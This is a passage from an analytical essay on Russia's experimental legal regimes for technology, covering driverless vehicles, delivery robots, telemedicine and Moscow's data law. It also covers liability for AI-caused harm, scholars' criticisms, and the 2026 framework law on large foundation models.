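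The bill makes whoever was controlling the vehicle's movement liable for any harm, taking account of the level of automation, but according to RAPSI it does not specify who that is when the car is driving itself. If the controller is not liable, the owner is, and an insurer can recover its money from an owner who failed to install a compulsory software update. An injured pedestrian should therefore usually have someone to claim from, but the owner, the remote operator and the developer could argue for a long time over who pays. It is odd that this is still unsettled after more than four years of trials, since it is the first question a driverless car raises. The bill also sets no penalties for breaking the rules, and the Ministry of Transport has until 1 September 2027 to prepare separate amendments on them.

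### Delivery robots

In September 2026, while the bill was on its way to parliament, the prime minister signed a decree opening another regime, for small delivery robots that officials call rovers. The regime runs for three years in 34 regions and Sirius, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В трети регионов РФ установили экспериментальный правовой режим для роверов* (2026). The robots should use cycle paths where they exist, at up to 25 kilometres an hour, and may otherwise use pavements and pedestrian areas. The limit is 10 kilometres an hour in pedestrian zones and 6 when crossing a road. SberLogistics is among the participants, and Yandex welcomed having one set of rules across dozens of regions.

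Kolesnikov said that success would depend on how safely and naturally the robots fit into people's lives, not on their number. The figures in the decree, however, measure scale. Vesti's *Роверы выходят на дороги* (2026) reported that by the end of the third year the fleet could reach 12,000 robots and a combined 10.8 million kilometres, or 900 kilometres for each robot in the final fleet. Counts of collisions with pedestrians, or of complaints from wheelchair users on the same pavements, would come closer to measuring the success Kolesnikov describes.

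### Medicine

Kovalenko describes three medical regimes that were in force in November 2025. The first, from December 2022, was for "personal medical assistants", a scheme for monitoring patients' health remotely. The second, a telemedicine regime from July 2023, lets doctors, within limits, correct a diagnosis or prescribe remote monitoring without seeing the patient in person. Its programme sets out what the clinic must tell patients, how to handle a first consultation, when the patient must consent and what the clinic's information system must be able to do. The clinic develops the technology itself. The third, from 31 October 2025, lets patients sign a consent to treatment, or a refusal, with an electronic graphic signature.

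None of the three depends on AI. A monitoring service may well use software to pick out worrying readings, but the rules at issue concern what a doctor may do remotely and what counts as a signature. In late 2024 the Ministry of Economic Development was considering applications for AI projects in health care, according to www1.ru, so later regimes may deal with AI more directly.

The personal medical assistants regime is the only one so far to go from a temporary exemption to a decision on permanent rules, which is a real achievement for the mechanism. Kolesnikov told the senators that the results were successful and had led to a decision to change the rules so that patients can use remote monitoring. "Successful" has a narrow meaning here. The Federation Council's *Представлен государственный доклад о реализации экспериментальных правовых режимов* (2026) reports Kolesnikov as saying that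 a regime leads to a change in the basic rules when it has met all its indicators. A regime can meet its indicators by enrolling enough patients and transmitting enough readings. To know whether remote monitoring prevents strokes or hospital admissions, doctors would have to compare monitored patients with similar patients who had ordinary care.

### Moscow's scan-reading experiment

258-FZ does not seem to have been the legal basis for Moscow's use of AI to read medical scans, though people often credit the experimental regimes with it. None of the three medical regimes that Kovalenko describes covers that use.

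123-FZ is more likely to have helped, because developers need large numbers of scans to train a model and the law opened access to depersonalised data. A city with its own hospitals may not need an exemption to use the finished software if a radiologist still reads each scan, with the software's findings as an aid, and signs the report.

After the original term of 123-FZ ended in July 2025, at least two new tests in Moscow were based on national decrees. The electronic signature regime of October 2025 lets Moscow's health department choose the clinics and set the terms of entry, much as 123-FZ let the city run its own register. Moscow is also one of the territories for the delivery robot tests.

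### The forecasts from Parshin's ministry

No claim about the regimes can be traced to Parshin himself, so the only forecasts to check are in his ministry's 2021 paper for the ITU. No regime had finished by the time he left office.

Yandex got permission for a driverless taxi in Moscow, though under the national law. The ministry expected a great improvement in the city's transport. That would show up in journey times, fares or accidents, but the official figures for the regimes give the number of users instead.

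The July 2023 telemedicine regime, also under 258-FZ, lets doctors correct a diagnosis remotely, which usually means that one already exists. This is more cautious than the remote diagnosis that the ministry forecast for MTS.

Checking the ministry's promise about privacy in the Moscow experiment requires evidence such as audits, leaks and complaints, because counts of companies and users don't measure privacy.

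The forecast was that companies could bring a technology to market after a successful test. So far, this has happened only with remote health monitoring. Makers of driverless vehicles will have to wait until September 2027 at the earliest, and drone operators are still looking for a business model.

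## Objections to the regimes and the replies

Russian legal scholars have criticised the regimes on several grounds, though most of them want to repair the system rather than abolish it.

### Few regimes, slow approval and many drones

Evgenii Solomatin, a postgraduate at the Russian foreign ministry's university, argues in *Экспериментальные правовые режимы как инструмент противодействия дегуманизации технологий* (2025) that the approval process is highly centralised and requires so many separate legal acts that some businesses may never propose a project. He prefers the approach of regulators such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which in his view advise and support companies more than they control them.

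The figures give him some support. By June 2025 applicants had filed 239 proposals and the register held 18 regimes, about one for every thirteen proposals. But the ratio is hard to interpret because some proposals were presumably weak, others may have ended up in the same decree, as four companies did in the Sber Automotive draft, and one regime can admit dozens of companies. Judging the process fairly would require knowing what happened to the other proposals and how long the successful ones took, compared with the seventeen weeks in the law's timetable.

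Officials' own behaviour may be better evidence. Alexey Yefremov, a professor at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, notes in *Перспективы развития экспериментального правового регулирования в сфере цифровых и технологических инноваций* (2024) that the government has issued several dozen decrees on experiments, many involving digital technology, without using 258-FZ. Kovalenko cites an experiment with electronic data exchange in long-distance bus travel, which the government ordered on 11 November 2025, two days before it set up the new regime for driverless vehicles. A ministry that needs no exemption from a federal law has little reason to go through the longer procedure. This reserves the regimes for cases that need them, but it scatters Russia's experiments across dozens of unrelated decrees.

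The rules on flight permission gave drone operators an obvious reason to apply, which explains the concentration on drones. The objection is more serious for AI, because the drone and medical regimes involve so little of it that the number of regimes overstates how much AI Russia has tested.

Parliament responded in June 2026 with a bill by senators Andrey Yatskin, Andrey Klishas and Artem Sheikin. According to Sostav's *Госдума приняла закон, упрощающий запуск экспериментов с ИИ* (2026), it raises the maximum term of a regime from three years to five. A longer term makes applying more worthwhile, but it doesn't help companies waiting to join. It also gives ministries two more years before they must decide on permanent rules.

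### Who pays when AI injures someone

Solomatin's main example of harm comes from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors found no grounds for a criminal case against the company. A court instead held the operator at the wheel responsible and sentenced her to three years' probation.

Criminal blame is separate from compensation. The Russian rules on compensation protect injured people fairly well, since participants are liable even when they follow their programmes. But an injured person still has to show what the system did, and the company has to be able to pay.

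Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 deals with both difficulties. It amended 258-FZ to create a special procedure for harm involving AI, with liability insurance, record-keeping and a commission that examines the damage. The insurance protects the victim if the company cannot pay. The records and the commission help establish what happened, which matters because a pedestrian has no access to a car's software logs. The Sber Automotive draft had already included recorders and extra insurance.

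Yefremov supports the procedure and objects only that it covers just AI, not other new technologies tested under the regimes. Suppose a cargo drone falls on someone in Bashkortostan. The special procedure should apply if the drone's navigation software used AI and misread the terrain, but not if a rotor came off. The injured person cannot know which happened, and finding out is much of the commission's job. Yefremov's extension would remove that problem at little cost, since the companies need insurance anyway.

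There is a larger gap after a test ends. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported in June that the drafters of the general AI law had removed liability for the results of neural networks and left it to later by-laws. Someone hurt by an AI product during a regime could therefore have more help than someone hurt by the same product on the open market. Driverless vehicles will be an exception if parliament passes the November bill. To judge whether the 2024 procedure works, outsiders would need to see the number of claims, the sums insurers paid and the commission's findings. Publishing one investigation of a serious accident would be a good start.

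### Personal data and people who never agreed to the test

The objection to the Moscow law, 123-FZ, is about a less visible harm, the identification of people from depersonalised data. Russian law treats data as depersonalised if nobody can tell whose they are without additional information, which means that someone who has that information can. For example, an employer who knows when a worker was off sick could recognise the worker's unnamed hospital scan from the date, the clinic and the patient's age.

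Solomatin warns that autonomous systems often leak biometric and personal data. He also cites a survey in which a considerable share of respondents feared for their privacy when companies use AI. The survey came from the Eurasian Economic Commission, the executive body of the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of Russia and four neighbours.

Defenders of the Moscow law can point out that participants work under agreements with the city and may not pass the data to outsiders. Developers also need scans from a large number of patients, and scans only from people who answered a consent form might not represent other patients well. These points are reasonable, but the restrictions limit who sees the data, and patients still have no say in whether a company uses it.

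The Moscow arrangement also looks less and less temporary. In March 2026, eight months after its original term ended, Ilya Pashchenko, a lawyer at Kuban State University, still listed 123-FZ among the rules that govern AI in Russia. The law's full title, as given in his *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), now also includes the processing of personal data for "regional data sets" and access to those sets. People might accept a privacy risk in a five-year test and reasonably refuse it in a standing system. An independent audit would settle much of this dispute. Specialists would try to identify people in a sample of the data, and the city would publish how often they succeeded.

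Solomatin proposes five principles for an agreement on sandboxes that the Eurasian Economic Union is drafting:

- no violation of human rights
- voluntary participation
- transparency
- openness
- the safety of individuals and society

The principles are sound, but 258-FZ already contains close equivalents, as Solomatin himself notes. He is mostly recommending Russia's rules to its neighbours.

Voluntary participation is the hardest of the five to apply. A passenger can decline a driverless taxi, but nobody can get consent from everyone who crosses the road in front of it. Their real protection is a limit on the risk. 258-FZ prohibits tests that carry a high risk to vital interests. Solomatin approves, but he calls such guarantees partly nominal unless regulators and experts keep monitoring each project. The driverless regimes partly support his point. The government allowed cars without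 a driver onto public roads, so it must have decided that the risk to life was not high. That may well be correct for a slow car with a remote operator, but pedestrians should be able to read the reasoning.

He also wants wider public discussion of each proposal and case-by-case decisions that draw on expert opinion. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the procedure already costs applicants too much. Regulators could perhaps address both concerns by setting much stricter requirements for driverless lorries than for electronic signatures.

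### What the state learns

Marina Davydova, a law professor from Volgograd, disputes that the regimes test legal rules. She argued at a forum in Nizhny Novgorod in September 2024 that a legal experiment tries out a legal solution to a problem, whereas a Russian regime is temporary deregulation that lets a company try out a technology. Baranov, Krotkova and Baranova (2024) describe the forum in *Правовое экспериментирование*.

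Her example is telemedicine. Russian law has allowed remote consultations since 2017 and the technology is ordinary, yet lawmakers have not found rules under which such services spread widely. Davydova suggested that the telemedicine regime ran into difficulty because it tested the technology when the unresolved question was how to regulate it. If she is right, the government should have tested several sets of rules side by side. For instance, some clinics could have required the first visit to be in person while others allowed it by video, and officials could then have compared how often each group missed a diagnosis.

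This is the most damaging academic criticism, because the public case for the regimes is that they show lawmakers which rules work. But a company can learn a great deal about its own product from a regime while the state learns only that nothing terrible happened under one set of exemptions.

At the same forum, the economist Sergey Afontsev raised the problem that a finding can be correct for the people in an experiment but wrong for another region or industry. Yandex's trial in Yasenevo, for example, could go perfectly and still provide little evidence of how the technology would work in a town with worse roads and no metro.

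Yefremov wants evaluation to produce reliable conclusions about the experiments themselves, whereas the present system assesses the legal regimes around them. 169-FZ introduced an annual state report on the regimes. He found that the ministry's August 2024 draft rules for the report did not clearly define whose activities it covers, had no firm structure or timetable, and treated monitoring data as indicators. Each regime also has its own measures of success, so he recommends a common list for the whole system. Solomatin (2024), in *К вопросу о правовом регулировании экспериментальных правовых режимов…*, likewise lists the lack of common criteria among the risks of sandboxes in the Eurasian Economic Union, along with the risk that companies use the easier terms of entry to get around consumer protection and competition law.

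The ministry can reply that every programme sets its indicators in advance, and that there is now an annual report, which Kolesnikov presented in July 2026. But indicators such as mileage and enrolment do not measure safety, even if officials choose them in advance.

Yefremov himself proposes that the regimes serve national goals such as technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology. That could make matters worse, because a Russian-made system that performs poorly could then count as a success.

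Kovalenko's complaint about muddled terms matters in practice, because anyone who compares success rates needs to know what is being counted. Scholars and officials use "regime", "pilot", "legal experiment" and "sandbox" interchangeably, and the Ministry of Economic Development called its 18 regimes "experiments" in an economic forecast. Vladimir Baranov, who founded the Nizhny Novgorod forum, proposed a centre that would record and analyse every legal experiment, including the failures and those that never got beyond planning. Such a centre would be cheap and useful. In the meantime, the obvious test is the personal medical assistants regime, the first to finish. If the ministry published its 2022 targets beside the results, readers could judge what "successful" meant.

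### General-purpose models

A driverless lorry needs an exemption because the law is written for vehicles with drivers. A company that releases a chatbot faces no comparable obstacle, so it needs no exemption. The government also cannot easily confine a model that millions of people use online to a few districts or to an initial hundred hours of supervised operation.

Kovalenko's reading of 258-FZ supports the same conclusion. One of the law's principles is to keep departures from the general rules to a minimum, and she concludes that the regimes are not meant to introduce new legal institutions. She notes that legislators declined to use a regime for the digital rouble, the central bank's electronic currency, because it affects the monetary basis of the constitutional order. If she is right, Russia could not expect a law on general-purpose AI to develop from the regimes.

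The June 2026 bill, however, would allow regimes in fields that have no general regulation, including AI, as RAPSI's *Эксперименты с цифровыми инновациями разрешат без правового барьера* (2026) reported when the upper house approved it on 17 June. This would remove the formal obstacle, but a developer would still have little reason to volunteer for rules that its competitors can ignore, unless it gets data or legal certainty in return. The regimes are better suited to particular uses of a model. For example, a hospital that wants a language model to write discharge notes may well run into rules on medical records, which a regime could lift. The first applications under the new provision will show whether developers of general models want such regimes.

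The alternative to the regimes is a general statute. Alexander Khinshtein, then chair of the State Duma's committee on information policy, called for a separate AI law in 2024. The government, through Grigorenko, at first promised two years without AI legislation, but the Ministry of Digital Development published its framework bill in March 2026.

Pashchenko calls the bill the first on AI that a federal ministry had officially published, and he welcomed having a text to debate. He mainly criticises it for leaving the substance to by-laws: the criteria for risk, the procedures for checking models, the safety requirements and the means of control. He accepts that ministries can correct by-laws quickly, but thinks these questions are too important to leave out of the statute. The bill listed a risk-based approach among its principles, but it set no risk levels and no consequences for when a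 risk materialises. It provided for support for "sovereign" and "national" models without defining the difference between them. A third category, "trusted" models, was for state information systems and important critical infrastructure, and the criteria for trusted models were also to be set later.

The drafters had strikingly little to say about risk after four years of regimes, though they could hardly have learned how to grade a language model from drone flights and remote consultations. Pashchenko's summary of the existing AI rules names a 2019 presidential decree and the Moscow law but omits 258-FZ. The national regimes seem to have had little influence on the general law, and parliament dealt with them separately in the June bill.

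The framework bill changed considerably before it passed. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that it originally covered the whole AI market. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Presidential Council for Codification, which reviews civil legislation, criticised the original, and describes the adopted text as mainly an incentive for developers. The signed law concentrates on large foundation models, which Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports must have at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That threshold is low, since a model of that size can run on a phone. The source for the rules on models and copyright is Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026), and the source for the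 labelling rule is www1.ru's account of the June text.

| | Bill of March 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The whole AI market | Large foundation models |
| Sovereign and national models | No stated difference | National models may use open foreign components; sovereign models may not |
| Labels on AI content | Provisions on labelling generated material | Developers and platforms only have to let users add a label |
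| Copyright | User agreements must mention the risk of reproducing protected works | Training Russian models on publicly available material is not infringement |

The Duma passed the bill at first reading on 7 July and at third reading only a day later. The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Vesti's *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России* (2026) reported Putin's signature on 26 July. The main provisions were due to take effect in September 2026 and others on 1 March 2027, according to Izvestia's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026). The law has only 13 articles. In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) expected the first by-laws in autumn 2026. Whether Pashchenko's objection holds will depend on what those by-laws contain.

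Khinshtein thus got a separate law, but it is much closer to Grigorenko's wish to avoid early restrictions. It overlaps little with the regimes, because the legal definition of a large foundation model requires it to perform many different tasks and to serve as a basis for other software, which a driving system does not do. The new law on general models does not settle liability, while the law on the regimes, which covers tests of particular products, includes a procedure for cases of harm.

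Parshin's former ministry gains powers under the new arrangement. The text that passed first reading made it the authorised body for AI, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026). In July, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Минцифры наделяется полномочиями по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026) described draft amendments to the ministry's statute that would let it help make AI policy and regulation. The ministry would also coordinate the introduction of AI in government and key industries, support large foundation models and propose ways to assess how well AI projects work. The Ministry of Economic Development keeps control of the regimes, so a company that wants to test a large model in a hospital may have to deal with both ministries.
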